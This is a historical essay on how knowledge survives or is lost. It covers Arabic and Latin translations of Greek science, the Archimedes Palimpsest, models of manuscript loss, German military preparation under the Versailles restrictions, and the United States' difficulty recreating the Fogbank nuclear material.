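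Qatar Digital Library's *Arabic Translations of Ptolemy's Almagest* lists five versions of the work: one in Syriac, an Arabic one from about 800, one by al-Hajjaj, one by Ishaq ibn Hunayn, and a corrected text of Ishaq's by the mathematician Thabit ibn Qurra. Al-Hajjaj had help from a Greek named Sergius. Qatar Digital Library dates his version to 827–828, but *The Biographical Encyclopedia of Astronomers* gives its date and patron as unknown. Ishaq worked for a vizier who held office from 879 to 890. Three of the five versions are lost, including Ishaq's text before Thabit's corrections. The other two survive in a dozen manuscripts, only four of which are complete.

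Having several versions helped readers catch mistakes. The *Almagest* includes a catalogue of about a thousand stars and their positions. A miscopied number puts a star in the wrong place, and readers can't easily correct it from context, as they often can with a garbled word. In twelfth-century Damascus, Ibn al-Salah compared all five versions and wrote a study of the errors that had entered the catalogue.

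Ishaq's father, Hunayn ibn Ishaq, was a Christian physician who read Greek, Syriac and Arabic and became the leading translator of Galen. He left a list of 129 of Galen's works that names many of the translators and the people who paid them. Many of his Syriac versions were for fellow Christian doctors, while his Arabic ones often went to Muslim patrons. Where he could, he compared several Greek manuscripts before translating. He searched Mesopotamia, Syria, Palestine and Egypt for Galen's *On Demonstration* but found only about half of it, in Damascus, and nobody has found the whole work since.

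Some Greek science now survives only because of these translators. Greek manuscripts of the *Conics*, Apollonius's treatise on ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas, contain only the first four of its eight books. Ninth-century translators put the first seven into Arabic (Pearse, *The Transmission of the Works of Apollonius of Perge*). Three of Ptolemy's shorter works are mostly lost in Greek but survive in Arabic or Latin (Juste, van Dalen and colleagues, *Ptolemy's Science of the Stars in the Middle Ages*, 2020).

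### New science in Arabic

Arabic-language scholars preserved Greek books and also did a great deal of new work. Historians of science make this point against popular histories, which often cast these scholars as custodians who looked after the books until Europeans were ready for them. The mathematician Ibn al-Haytham copied out the oldest surviving Arabic manuscript of the *Conics* in 1024. He also tried to reconstruct the missing eighth book, and he wrote a treatise attacking Ptolemy for making planets move evenly around points that were not the centres of their circles.

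Other scholars went further and replaced parts of the Greek theories. In thirteenth-century Iran, Nasir al-Din al-Tusi avoided some of Ptolemy's awkward motions by using a circle that rolls inside another of twice its diameter, which makes a point on the smaller circle move back and forth in a straight line. Copernicus used the same device in 1543, and historians still argue over whether he learned of it or thought of it himself. Galen had taught that blood seeps through invisible pores between the two sides of the heart. Ibn al-Nafis, who worked in Cairo in the thirteenth century, denied that the pores exist and argued that the blood goes through the lungs, about three centuries before European anatomists published the same conclusion.

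Patrons in Baghdad paid for versions of the *Almagest* because astronomers and astrologers were using it, and it stayed intelligible because each generation trained people to work with it. The custodian story, in which Arabic scholars preserved Greek texts for Europe, therefore also misdescribes how the texts survived. Mathematical astronomy remained in use in Arabic and was missing only from Latin Europe, which received the Greek texts together with several centuries of corrections and criticism.

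### The *Almagest* in Latin

Between about 1130 and 1185, three people translated the *Almagest* into Latin, each apparently unaware of the others. Qatar Digital Library's *Latin Reception of the Arabic Tradition of the Almagest* traces what happened to their translations.

| Place and date | Source language | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Antioch, before 1150 | Arabic | One incomplete copy; no known influence |
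| Palermo, probably early 1160s | Greek | Three copies, and the preface in a fourth; some readers, mostly in Italy |
| Toledo, 1175–1185 | Arabic | Standard across western Europe; in print from 1515 |

The Latin translation that spread was Gerard of Cremona's, made in Toledo, although it followed the Arabic so closely that many of its sentences are hard to understand. The Antioch translation by Abd al-Masih of Winchester was better, written in readable and technically accurate Latin. The Qatar Digital Library concludes that circumstances mattered as much as quality in determining which version spread. Toledo had been a centre of Arabic learning until Christians took it in 1085, and it still had the manuscripts and people who could explain them.

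Gerard, who had come from Italy out of "love for the Almagest", needed those people. The cathedral in Toledo probably supported him. Krisciunas and Bistué (2017), in *Where Did Copernicus Obtain the Tools to Build His Heliocentric Model?*, name his helper as Galib, a Mozarab (a Christian who had adopted Arabic language and customs). Gerard used al-Hajjaj's version for most of the first nine books and Thabit's corrected text for the last four and the star catalogue, probably because he obtained the manuscripts at different times. His Latin readers therefore benefited from Thabit's corrections.

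Latin readers also received work by Galen with an Arabic commentary. According to the encyclopedia article *Gerard of Cremona*, Gerard translated Galen's *Tegni*, a short introduction to medicine, with a commentary by the Egyptian physician Ali ibn Ridwan.

Europe did not immediately produce astronomers who could improve on the *Almagest* once it was available in Latin. Qatar Digital Library describes European astronomy as a "passive reception" of Ptolemy until the fifteenth century, which would mean a delay of more than two hundred years after Gerard finished his translation. Juste and colleagues instead credit medieval Latin scholars with criticising and improving Ptolemy's models, as Arabic scholars did. But they note that most of the Latin manuscripts remain unexplored, so the length of the delay is uncertain.

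### Archimedes in a prayer book

Archimedes' works reached Latin readers mainly from Greek, through very few manuscripts. According to Museo Galileo, only his *Measurement of the Circle* circulated in the West before the thirteenth century. The Greek texts of his other works depended on three Byzantine manuscripts, which scholars call A, B and C. A and B passed from the Norman kings of Sicily to the popes. William of Moerbeke, a Dominican friar at the papal court, translated most of their contents in 1269, but the mathematics was difficult and few people copied his version.

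Manuscript B was last recorded in the early fourteenth century. By then A also attracted little interest, and it was rarely copied until the fifteenth century, when Pope Nicholas V ordered a new translation and collectors had the Greek copied. A printer in Basel published the Greek text in 1544. A was last known to be in use that same year, and it is now lost too.

Manuscript C is now known as the Archimedes Palimpsest. A palimpsest is a book written on parchment that had an earlier text scraped off it. A scribe in Constantinople copied the manuscript in the later tenth century. Crusaders sacked the city in 1204, and the manuscript somehow reached Jerusalem, where scribes making a prayer book took parchment from it and six other books. According to the website of The Archimedes Palimpsest, they scraped off the writing, cut each double sheet down the middle, turned the halves sideways and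 folded them into a book half the size. The prayers, which they finished in April 1229, run at right angles to the mathematics.

Scribes erased a manuscript of Archimedes' works and reused the parchment for a prayer book. This may have saved the works, since a monastery had more use for a book of prayers than for one on geometry and was more likely to keep it. The prayer book contains the only known copy of *The Method*, in which Archimedes explains how he found some of his results by imagining slices of solids balanced on a lever. It also contains the only surviving Greek text of *On Floating Bodies*.

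For centuries no reader could tell what the book was. The biblical scholar Constantin von Tischendorf saw it in the 1840s, noted that it contained some mathematics, and evidently took a leaf. In 1899 a cataloguer printed a few lines of the erased text. Johan Ludvig Heiberg, a Danish expert on Archimedes, recognised them, and in 1906 he went to Constantinople to read and photograph the manuscript.

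Mathematicians gained little new technique from *The Method*. They had developed similar ways of slicing areas and volumes without it in the seventeenth century, while the manuscript was in a monastery. But the manuscript greatly changed what historians knew about Archimedes.

The manuscript suffered further damage after its discovery. After 1908 it passed into private hands, where it grew badly mouldy and lost three leaves of Archimedes. Someone also painted four pictures of the evangelists over the text after 1929. Heiberg's photographs are now the best source for some damaged passages. CNRS's *Lost page of the Archimedes Palimpsest identified in Blois, central France* (2026) reports that Victor Gysembergh found one of the missing leaves in a museum and matched it to one of these photographs. One side is still largely legible, and he plans to use X-rays to look for the text on the other,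 under a twentieth-century painting of the prophet Daniel.

### The Antikythera mechanism

*The Method* could be read again after nearly seven hundred years because a written copy survived, but a craft that nobody practises or writes down cannot be recovered this way. In 1901 divers brought up a corroded lump of bronze containing gears from a ship that had sunk off the Greek island of Antikythera in the first century BC. Researchers have found 30 gears in the surviving fragments. The user turned a knob to move pointers that showed the date, the positions of the sun and moon, and the months in which eclipses could occur. A pin on one gear slid in a slot on another, making the moon's pointer speed up and slow down as the real moon does.

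The astronomy behind the device survived in books. The *Almagest* describes the moon's uneven motion in detail, and generations of readers in Greek, Arabic and Latin could calculate it. But no surviving ancient text explains how to lay out and cut such gears. Archimedes is said to have written a book on building models of the heavens, which is lost. Most of the skill was probably tacit knowledge in a few workshops with rich customers, and would have been lost when the last trained craftsman died.

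People continued to make simpler geared devices. A Byzantine portable sundial from around AD 500 has a small geared calendar, and al-Biruni described a similar device in Arabic about five centuries later. No later device as complex as the Antikythera mechanism is known until the astronomical clocks of fourteenth-century Europe. The makers of those clocks worked from Ptolemy's theories and drove their machines with falling weights, so they seem to have reinvented the craft with help from the surviving astronomy. The gap of more than a thousand years may partly reflect lost evidence, since people melted down old bronze and the Antikythera mechanism escaped only because it was at the bottom of the sea.

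### Estimating the lost works

Scholars know of some lost books from quotations and library lists, but others left no trace. Kestemont and colleagues borrowed the unseen-species formula from ecology to estimate the total number of lost works, including both kinds. The estimate is *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂), where *f*₁ is the number of works that survive in one copy and *f*₂ is the number that survive in two. For example, if 60 works survive in one copy and 20 in two, the estimate is 90 lost works.

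The formula is easiest to justify when copies survive at random and every work has the same average number of surviving copies, *m*. The expected number of works with one copy is then *m* times the number with none, and the expected number with two is *m*/2 times the number with one. In the example, the works with two copies are a third as numerous as those with one, so *m* is two-thirds. The 60 works with one copy should therefore be two-thirds of the number with none, which means that 90 works have no surviving copy. Real works differ in popularity, so the formula gives a minimum.

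An estimated 68% of medieval heroic and chivalric fiction works survive overall, but the rate varies widely by language. The estimate is 79% for works in German and 39% for those in English.

How evenly copies were spread among works accounts for some of these differences. Imagine ten works with 100 copies between them, each copy having a 9% chance of surviving. If every work has ten copies, about six of the works should survive. If one work has 91 copies and the other nine have one each, the first is almost certain to survive, but probably at most one of the others will. The same number of copies survives on average in both cases.

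Icelandic copies, like the Irish ones, were spread especially evenly, and Kestemont and colleagues suggested that isolated islands may preserve stories as they preserve species. The high figure for German is a problem for that idea. In Scientific American's *How Much Medieval Literature Has Been Lost?*, Carrie Manore, a mathematical modeller not involved in the study, found the idea interesting but thought it needed more work.

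The 68% survival figure for the romances can't be applied to Greek science. The romances were mostly written after 1100, on parchment or paper, while Greek science had to survive earlier changes, including the move from papyrus rolls to parchment books and the adoption of minuscule script. A text that wasn't recopied during one of these changes could lose all its copies together. Textbooks also displaced their predecessors. Ptolemy's *Almagest* relied heavily on the astronomer Hipparchus, and once people had it they had less reason to copy Hipparchus, most of whose work is lost.

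A count of Greek manuscripts alone would also treat three books of the *Conics* as lost, although they survive in translation. *Saved in translation?* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in French and Dutch romances. It lists 38 stories known to have existed in both languages and estimates that there were at least 57. Most of the difference comes from stories that survive in one language but have been lost in the other. The study found less evidence of stories lost in both, as one would expect if a translation serves as a spare copy. The margins of error are wide, and a translation made in the same region as the original would protect a text less than one made in Baghdad or Toledo.

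### Models of copying and loss

In 2005 the palaeontologist John Cisne estimated how well scientific texts survived by modelling manuscripts as a population, with copying as birth and destruction as death. He fitted the model to four technical works by Bede, an English monk of the early eighth century, including the standard medieval textbook on calculating the calendar. In the best fit, a manuscript was about 15 to 30 times as likely to be copied as destroyed, and had a half-life of four to nine centuries. Cisne concluded that many, perhaps most, of the technical works circulating in Latin in the early Middle Ages have survived. He suggested that most losses of ancient works happened earlier, when scribes moved from papyrus to parchment.

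In *Comment on “How Science Survived”*, Declercq (2005) replied that the model seriously underestimates the losses. The model implies that just under 300 copies of the calendar textbook existed in the ninth century, of which two in seven survive. But Charlemagne's empire had 880 cathedrals and monasteries, and many of their libraries owned several copies. Declercq put the total at 1,000 or more if England and Ireland are included, which would mean that less than a tenth of the copies survive. At that rate, a text with a dozen copies would have about a 66% chance of surviving, compared with about 98% if two in seven copies survive.

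Declercq also rejected the assumption of a constant rate of loss. More than 6,000 medieval books from some 500 British libraries can still be identified, and nearly half come from 14 libraries. Only one of the 109 books listed at a church in Bruges around 1265 survives. A book's survival evidently depended on what happened to its library, so copies in the same building were not lost independently. Cisne's choice of texts is another weakness, since a textbook that schools used for centuries is a poor guide to the survival of a treatise that hardly anyone could follow. In this respect, Bede's calendar was much more like the *Almagest* than like *The Method*.

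More recent simulations estimate heavier losses. In the version they published in July 2026, Camps and colleagues modeled three histories for French chivalric texts: steady copying, copying that declines as a work goes out of fashion, and a crisis that destroys half the manuscripts midway. Between 42% and 66% of works survived, but only 1.4% to 4.4% of manuscripts did. The half-life of a manuscript was 22 to 33 years, shorter than in their earlier version and a small fraction of Cisne's figure.

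Camps and colleagues also tested the unseen-species formula on their simulated manuscripts, for which they knew the true survival rate of works. The formula gave estimates of 87% to 90%, up to twice the true rate. The error may be smaller for real romances, because real copies are concentrated more heavily on popular works than simulated ones are, which affects the formula's estimates.

Works survived best in the simulation where scribes did most of their copying early, which suggests that authors could improve a book's chances by having several copies made at once. Hildegard of Bingen and Christine de Pizan both supervised the copying of their own works. Camps and colleagues propose extending the model to classical and scientific texts. For Greek science, the model would have to account for changes of script and for translations, which could preserve a work after its last Greek manuscript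 was lost.

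## German military power after 1918

Germany lost the First World War in November 1918, and the victors made it give up most of its weapons. In 1940 its army defeated France in six weeks. German officers of the 1920s were preparing for a revival, unlike most of the scribes and translators who had kept Greek science going because they had a use for it. The officers hid part of their work from foreign inspectors, and how much that part contributed to the later army is still disputed.

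### What the Treaty of Versailles took away

The Treaty of Versailles, which took effect in January 1920, limited the German army to 100,000 men, including 4,000 officers, in ten divisions. Soldiers had to enlist for twelve years, so that the army could not build a reserve by training men briefly and sending them home. The treaty also dissolved the Great General Staff, the corps of specially trained officers who had planned Germany's campaigns. It banned tanks, poison gas, submarines and military aircraft.

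The Allies then collected the equipment. A list in the U.S. State Department's *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)* includes about 6 million rifles and carbines, 130,000 machine guns, 15,700 warplanes and 315 submarines. The figures come from a March 1935 speech by Hitler and may be too high, since he wanted to show that Germany had met its obligations. But according to Burns and Urquidi's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), the French general in charge of the army inspections acknowledged that by 1923 the Allies had destroyed more material than Germany owned when the war began.

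The army did hide some weapons. In February 1927 its commander, General Wilhelm Heye, told the cabinet that the army had about 350,000 illegal rifles, 12,000 machine guns and 675 artillery pieces, with enough ammunition for one day of battle. The rifles were about 6% of the number on Hitler's list. The secret arms dumps therefore preserved little of Germany's military power, and people and designs were more important in preserving it.

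### The staff and the small army

General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, kept the General Staff's work going by spreading it over several offices. The main one was the Truppenamt, or Troop Office, with sections for operations, organisation, intelligence and training. It and two related offices had about 200 officers, nearly all from the old General Staff. The Allies called the Truppenamt an illegal substitute for the General Staff. Burns and Urquidi cite the historian Harold Gordon, who considered the office both legal and necessary.

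A week after the General Staff closed, Seeckt began setting up 57 committees to study the lessons of the war and write new manuals. According to *Transformation of the German Reichsheer*, a US Army paper, no other major combatant studied those lessons so systematically. The manuals assumed the weapons of a great power, including tanks that Germany did not have, and soldiers trained with dummies. As 1914-1918-online's *Military Lessons of the First World War* notes, writers have long cited the victory of 1940 as an example of learning the right lessons. They would probably have been much less interested in the committees if the campaign had failed.

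Seeckt also trained his small army to lead a larger one, by teaching men the duties of ranks above their own. Some writers claim that 40,000 of its 100,000 men were non-commissioned officers, such as sergeants. The share in the 1914 army was about 6%. Allied ambassadors ruled in 1926 that non-commissioned officers must not exceed a quarter of the enlisted men, but inspectors could count sergeants more easily than they could assess their training. The twelve-year enlistment rule limited the number of trained men, but it also gave those who served a long time to acquire the tacit knowledge that command requires, an effect the Allies are unlikely to have wanted.

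### Schools in the Soviet Union

Pilots, unlike staff officers, could not train with maps alone, so Seeckt found a place for them to fly in the Soviet Union, which was also isolated and wanted German technical help. The two countries restored diplomatic relations in the Treaty of Rapallo in April 1922. HistoryNet describes a secret military annex to the treaty, but Speidel (1953) writes in *Reichswehr und Rote Armee* that the military talks never led to formal treaties. Helm Speidel worked on the secret air programme and briefed the defence minister on it. His account is detailed, but he had an interest in presenting the programme as a success.

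The Reichswehr, Germany's armed forces at the time, began building an air base at Lipetsk, about 400 km south of Moscow, in 1924 and disguised it as part of a Soviet flying unit. Students learned the basics in Germany, at civilian flying schools and in associations such as Sportflug, one of several bodies that Kozak says trained pilots before 1926. They then went to Lipetsk to train in air combat, which could not be disguised as sport. Speidel counts about 120 fighter pilots who trained there between 1925 and 1933. Between 1928 and 1930, about 100 other officers trained as observers, who navigated and directed artillery fire from the air.

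Lipetsk cost 2 million marks a year, paid from a secret air budget of about 10 million. Officials removed this money from the defence budget before parliament saw it, and told only some ministers, civil servants and trusted deputies about it.

The training had serious gaps. The aircraft grew more out of date each year, and the pilots could not train properly at high altitude because they had no oxygen equipment. Partly for this reason they concentrated on low-level attack, and by the late 1920s they were fitting bombs to their fighters. The manuals dated from the end of the war, so teachers and students had to work out new tactics as they went along. Speidel claims that the graduates later needed only a short conversion course to fly modern fighters.

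Engineers also used Lipetsk to test military equipment they could not test openly in Germany. After the trials of 1931 the army chose six standard types of aircraft, two each for fighting, short-range reconnaissance and long-range reconnaissance. It prepared them for mass production but did not order them in quantity, because a stockpile would soon have been obsolete.

The Reichswehr opened a gas-warfare school near Saratov in about 1927 and a tank school at Kazan in about 1930. Work on gas did not go well. A factory near Samara closed in 1925 after disputes with the Soviets. Germany had the best chemical industry in Europe, but the army got little use from it because the big firms, including I.G. Farben, refused to help. They apparently feared for their foreign business. By 1931 officers in the Truppenamt doubted that the work on gas was worth continuing.

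The schools closed in 1933. The Reichswehr left Lipetsk on 12 October, according to Korrell's *Albatros- und Heinkel-Flugzeuge bei der Fliegerschule der Reichswehr in Lipezk* (2007).

### Designers and firms abroad

In 1922 the arms maker Krupp set up a front company in the Netherlands and staffed it with its submarine designers from Kiel. The German navy helped pay for it. Shipyards in Spain and Finland built prototypes, and the navy later based its first 26 postwar submarines on them. The company preserved more of Germany's ability to build submarines than drawings alone would have, because it kept a design team together and let the designers see how their boats performed at sea.

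German aircraft firms also worked abroad. Junkers had a plant in Russia, Heinkel worked in Sweden and Rohrbach in Denmark. Krupp controlled the Swedish gun maker Bofors from 1925 to 1935 and tested artillery there. In 1928 the army paid Krupp, Daimler and Rheinmetall to build two light tanks each. German officials maintained that private work in foreign countries did not break the letter of the treaty. Burns and Urquidi think the officials may have been right, even where the armed forces were paying for the work.

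### What the inspectors found

The Allies sent separate commissions to inspect the army, the navy and aviation. Article 205 of the Treaty of Versailles let their members go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, but they could not punish violations and had to ask their governments to put pressure on Berlin. The army commission had 337 officers and about 700 other staff, and by 1924 it had inspected nearly 7,000 factories. German liaison officers sometimes delayed visits or failed to turn up. In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district, over unpaid reparations, and inspections almost stopped for most of two years.

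The inspectors resumed work in September 1924 and made almost 800 visits. They found that the General Staff existed under another name and that the army was training short-term recruits. They also found surplus arms, unconverted factories and a militarized police force. In June 1925 the Allies sent Germany a list of thirteen violations, with several dozen specific charges.

The inspectors nevertheless left on 31 January 1927, mainly because relations had improved. Germany had accepted its western borders in the Locarno treaties of 1925 and joined the League of Nations in 1926, and Britain was impatient to finish. Germany had also made concessions, such as starting to demolish Krupp's gun-making plants. The last dispute was over new fortifications in the east. The Allies wanted 88 of them destroyed, Germany offered 20, and they settled on 28. The British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain,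 called the results "on the whole satisfactory and adequate" (Hansard, *Peace Treaties (Disarmament)*).

The commission's final report went to the League in July 1927 and was still unpublished in the League's archives when a member of parliament asked about it in 1933 (Hansard, 1933). Three days later a newspaper report, *Germany's Obligations*, carried extracts that a Belgian senator had made public. The extracts described hidden arms, and regulations suited to the army of a great power. The League had taken over the right to inspect Germany but never used it.

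Governments still learned a good deal from attachés, spies and published sources. In January 1930 the head of the British army, General Milne, listed eight kinds of violation. One clue was an entry for a "Generalstab", or general staff, in the defence ministry's telephone directory. He also reported an estimate that about 7,000 men had received illegal training in 1929. Two years later the British attaché in Berlin described anti-tank guns with steel carriages and wooden barrels. He thought the army could make the guns usable in a few hours if it had real barrels in store. Neither man considered the German army an immediate danger.

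In August 1933 France sent Britain a dossier on German rearmament. The British War Office agreed with about 90% of it, but the Foreign Office would not confirm this to the French. It did not want to upset the disarmament conference in Geneva, and it could not use evidence from secret sources as public proof. In January 1934 it warned that taking the matter to the League would bring the two countries into direct conflict, and France apparently dropped the idea.

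Burns and Urquidi conclude that ordinary intelligence was as effective as the inspectors at finding violations. This may be true, but the inspectors' evidence was easier to use because governments could cite it openly. Still, the Allies had plenty of such evidence in 1925 and settled for less than full compliance, so better detection would probably not have changed much.

### Rearmament after 1933

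Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. The army hardly grew in his first months, but late that year he ordered it to expand to 21 divisions. A shortage of weapons and equipment delayed the expansion for about 18 months. In March 1935 he announced that Germany had an air force, and that it would bring back conscription and have 36 divisions. The League's Council condemned the announcement in April, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army (Art. 159 to 163)*, but nobody enforced the treaty.

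| Date | Divisions | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Late 1933, ordered | 21 | 300,000 |
| March 1935, announced | 36 | 550,000 |
| September 1939, mobilised | Just over 100 | About 3.7 million |

Military spending rose from roughly 1% of national income in 1932 to between 15% and 20% in 1938. Estimates of total spending from 1933 to the outbreak of war centre on about 60 billion marks but vary a good deal, partly because the government hid some of the cost by paying firms with bills from a dummy company. Aircraft production rose from about 30 a month in 1933 to 425 a month in 1936. Krupp delivered its first five tanks in August 1933 and another hundred in 1934.

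### How much the secret work contributed

One view attributes Germany's military recovery mostly to the preparations of the 1920s. *Unleashing the Blitzkrieg*, a thesis on German doctrine, compares the army's ideas to software that officers wrote before they had modern hardware to run it on. *Blitzkrieg From the Ground Up* gives this view some support, describing Hitler as pushing for a larger army but having relatively little influence on how the forces were composed and trained.

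The other view emphasises money, industry and political will. The secret air budget came to about 100 million marks over ten years, or one six-hundredth of what Germany spent on rearmament after 1933. In 1931 the army had ten tanks and 70 aircraft, and in March 1933 it had ammunition for two weeks of war with Poland. Burns and Urquidi conclude that the evasions before Hitler added little to Germany's strength. Rearmament did not speed up much when the inspectors left in 1927, but it did when a government wanted a large army and paid for it, which suggests that inspection had not been the main obstacle.

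A small amount of early work can save years later, though the time Germany saved varied by weapon. Submarines are the strongest evidence that the secret programme saved time. The first new one entered service in June 1935, eleven days after Britain agreed that Germany could have them. Without the prototypes built abroad, the navy would probably have needed another two or three years. It still had only 57 submarines when war began, because the government had given priority to other things.

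Germany's air force benefited, but only briefly. The 120 fighter pilots from Lipetsk could fill about 13 squadrons of nine aircraft each, though they were more useful as instructors. Factories could start building the six approved types at once. Without the school and the designs, the first useful squadrons might have appeared a year or two later. But by 1939 Germany was flying newer aircraft, such as the Messerschmitt 109, which designers had begun after Hitler took power. The tank program gained less. The models tested at Kazan never went into mass production, and the first tank that did borrowed a good deal from a British design.

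The trained cadre probably mattered more than any of these, but it could not have been enough by itself. At the treaty's rate of 400 officers per division, 100 divisions would need 40,000, ten times as many as the treaty army had. Germany filled the gap with police officers, promoted sergeants, war veterans and new recruits, and was badly short of trained staff officers. Without an experienced core, the expansion would have been slower or the army worse. However, most of that core was legal. The United States expanded its army from about 190,000 in 1939 to more than 8 million in 1945 without a secret programme, though it had an open general staff and was free to develop any weapon.

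Money and political will explain the size of the German army and when it grew. The preparations of the 1920s explain part of its quality and a head start of perhaps one to three years in some branches. The time saved was useful to Hitler because Germany was still weak enough for France to stop it. French leaders did not realise how weak Germany was. In February 1934 Marshal Pétain told his government that Germany had 840,000 trained men, a figure that apparently included the Nazi party's part-time militias. France did not resist when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936.

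### West Germany and Japan after 1945

Military skill also survived the Second World War in Germany and Japan, though neither country has started a war since. *Von den Besiegten lernen?* (Howell, 2016) examines how former German commanders worked with the US Army on military history between 1945 and 1961. American officers used the resulting studies within their own army. In 1955 West Germany created new armed forces led by veterans of the old ones, and the new forces grew to nearly 500,000 people. Speidel's younger brother Hans, a general under Hitler, commanded NATO's land forces in central Europe from 1957. In Japan, Mitsubishi, which had built the Zero fighter, was assembling American jets by the later 1950s. Tadanao Miki, who had designed naval bombers, helped design the bullet train.

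Occupation is the most obvious difference between 1919 and 1945. After the First World War, the Allies occupied only the Rhineland and left the German government and officer corps in place. After 1945 they occupied all of Germany and Japan, abolished their armed forces and oversaw or ran their governments. Officers therefore had no official institution like the Truppenamt in which to continue their work. But the occupation of Japan ended in 1952 and that of West Germany in 1955, so occupation alone cannot explain the decades that followed.

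After 1945, alliances left West Germany and Japan with less need for independent military power and little chance of preparing a war in secret. West Germany joined NATO, placed its combat forces under NATO command and promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its soil. Japan accepted American bases and relied on American protection. American troops stayed in both countries, which protected them and reassured their neighbours. After 1918, by contrast, France and Britain had disagreed about enforcing the Treaty of Versailles, and the United States had stayed out of it.

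Political change must also have mattered, though democracy alone was not enough to prevent rearmament. Weimar Germany was a democracy, yet leading members of its cabinets knew about the secret rearmament and sometimes helped. After 1918, many Germans believed that their army had not really lost in the field, but few could believe the same in 1945, with foreign troops in Berlin and the regime's crimes on public record. Japan's postwar constitution renounced war, and its voters have been reluctant to change that.

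The economic incentives were also better. Both countries grew rich by exporting to their former enemies, whereas the Weimar Republic faced reparations and then the Depression. From 1952 West Germany also shared control of its coal and steel with France and four other countries, which made secret arms production harder. However, Germany had traded heavily with its neighbours before 1914 and still gone to war with them, so trade is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

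These changes happened at the same time in both countries, so it is hard to rank their importance. The end of the Cold War provides a partial test. In 1990 the wartime Allies gave up their remaining rights over Germany, and the Soviet threat was fading. Germany still agreed to limit its forces to 370,000 and later cut them to about half that, which is evidence against occupation as the lasting cause. But Germany was also a member of NATO, so the test does not separate the effect of alliance from that of politics. Alliance seems the stronger explanation for the first decades, when many former officers and officials were still in their posts, and political change for the later ones. Since 2022 both countries have raised military spending sharply, with encouragement from the United States.

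## A forgotten nuclear material: Fogbank

In the 1990s the United States stopped making Fogbank, a material used in several of its nuclear warheads. It took the plant apart and lost most of the people who understood the work. Nobody had asked it to give up this skill, whereas the German officers of the 1920s worked hard to keep skills that a treaty had banned. Getting the material back took eight years, even though the country still had its weapons laboratories, a large budget and the warheads themselves.

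Fogbank is the code name of a material used in nuclear warheads. Its composition and purpose there are secret, but much about its loss and recovery is public.

### How the process was lost

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank from 1975 to 1989. Warheads that used it included the W76, which American submarines carry on Trident missiles. In the early 1990s the government had no plans for more warheads that needed the material, so it decided to end production and dismantle the production facility. It kept only a small pilot plant that had made test quantities.

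The plans changed in 1996, when the Department of Energy began refurbishing old warheads to last another 20 to 30 years. The United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so replacing ageing parts with identical ones was safer than introducing new designs. In 2000 the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) started work on the W76 and needed new Fogbank.

The NNSA recognised from the start that Fogbank was one of the programme's greatest risks, according to *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The original makers had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left. The NNSA sensibly planned to build a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, study the process in the pilot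 plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute that was easier to make.

The NNSA carried out each part of its plan late or only partly. The new plant was supposed to start in March 2005 but opened about a year late. Nobody had built a manufacturing facility at Y-12 for 30 years, and the NNSA and its contractor disagreed over which safety rules applied. The agency chose stricter rules late in the project, so the contractor had to install earthquake-resistant equipment. The W76 programme manager had no authority over the construction project and could not settle the dispute. The NNSA had also moved the pilot plant's money to other warheads, so work there stopped after 2003 and resumed in 2004.

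The NNSA had considered a substitute in 2000 but soon dropped the idea. Computer models could not yet show that another material would behave the same way, and the Navy trusted Fogbank because it had worked in nuclear tests. The agency was also confident that it could make Fogbank again because it had done so before. In a review of another refurbishment, it had cautioned staff against reasoning that "we did it before so we can do it again".

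### An impurity nobody knew about

Engineers at the new plant reconstructed the old process from the surviving records, but in March 2007 they found problems with their final batches. The NNSA declared a "Code Blue", which gave Fogbank priority at its laboratories and factories. The agency still missed its September 2007 deadline for the first refurbished warhead, which it finished a year later.

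According to a 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, the original purification process left behind an impurity that slightly altered the structure of the material. A later stage of production depended on that alteration. Modern purification removed more of the impurity, which made the new Fogbank worse. The original makers had never tested for the effect, controlled it or written it down. Once the engineers understood the effect, they worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added it in a separate step and monitored the amount.

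This lost knowledge was unusual because the original makers had never had it. A retired operator could have demonstrated every step without knowing to warn anyone about cleaner ingredients. Fuller notes on what the operators knew would not have helped, though routine chemical analyses of the old ingredients might have. The old plant made good Fogbank because of a feature that nobody had chosen and that disappeared with the plant. The Iranian centrifuge builders had the opposite problem, since contamination they had overlooked was ruining their machines. In both cases the cause was easy to write down once someone had found it. The people who make Fogbank now probably understand it better than those who made it first.

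GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. The NNSA spent $22 million fixing production and $23 million on a substitute, which it had resumed work on in March 2007. The other $24 million kept the Pantex assembly plant in Texas on standby, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills. Accounts that give a total of $92 million count the $23 million twice.

### Lost knowledge or bad management

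GAO wrote that the NNSA "had lost knowledge" of how to make Fogbank. The agency denied this in a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said it had never forgotten the recipe and had met only the difficulties expected when starting to produce a complex material, though it conceded that the loss of experienced staff had made the task harder. It also said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

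The denial is hard to reconcile with the story of the impurity. The NNSA may well have kept a written recipe, but following it did not produce usable Fogbank.

In May 2009 the *Los Angeles Times* presented the delay as apparent support for long-standing fears that the Energy Department was losing its technical expertise, but others blamed management. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009) replied that GAO had described a badly run programme, not one that lacked expertise. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the campaign group NukeWatch, concluded from the Los Alamos article that Fogbank production had only needed some emphasis. Both sides had an interest in the explanation they favoured. People who wanted new warheads and factories could cite lost expertise in support, while their opponents preferred to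 blame a problem that better management could fix.

The dates suggest that both explanations are right. The plant opened in about March 2006, serious trouble appeared a year later, and production was working by spring 2008. Relearning the process therefore took about two years, as the NNSA had estimated. If the plant had opened on time, the two years would have ended in spring 2007, several months before the first warhead was due. The NNSA needed that time because knowledge had been lost, but did not have it because of bad management. Management may not have improved much since. GAO later closed its recommendation for more realistic schedules as "not implemented" and noted that the problem persisted.

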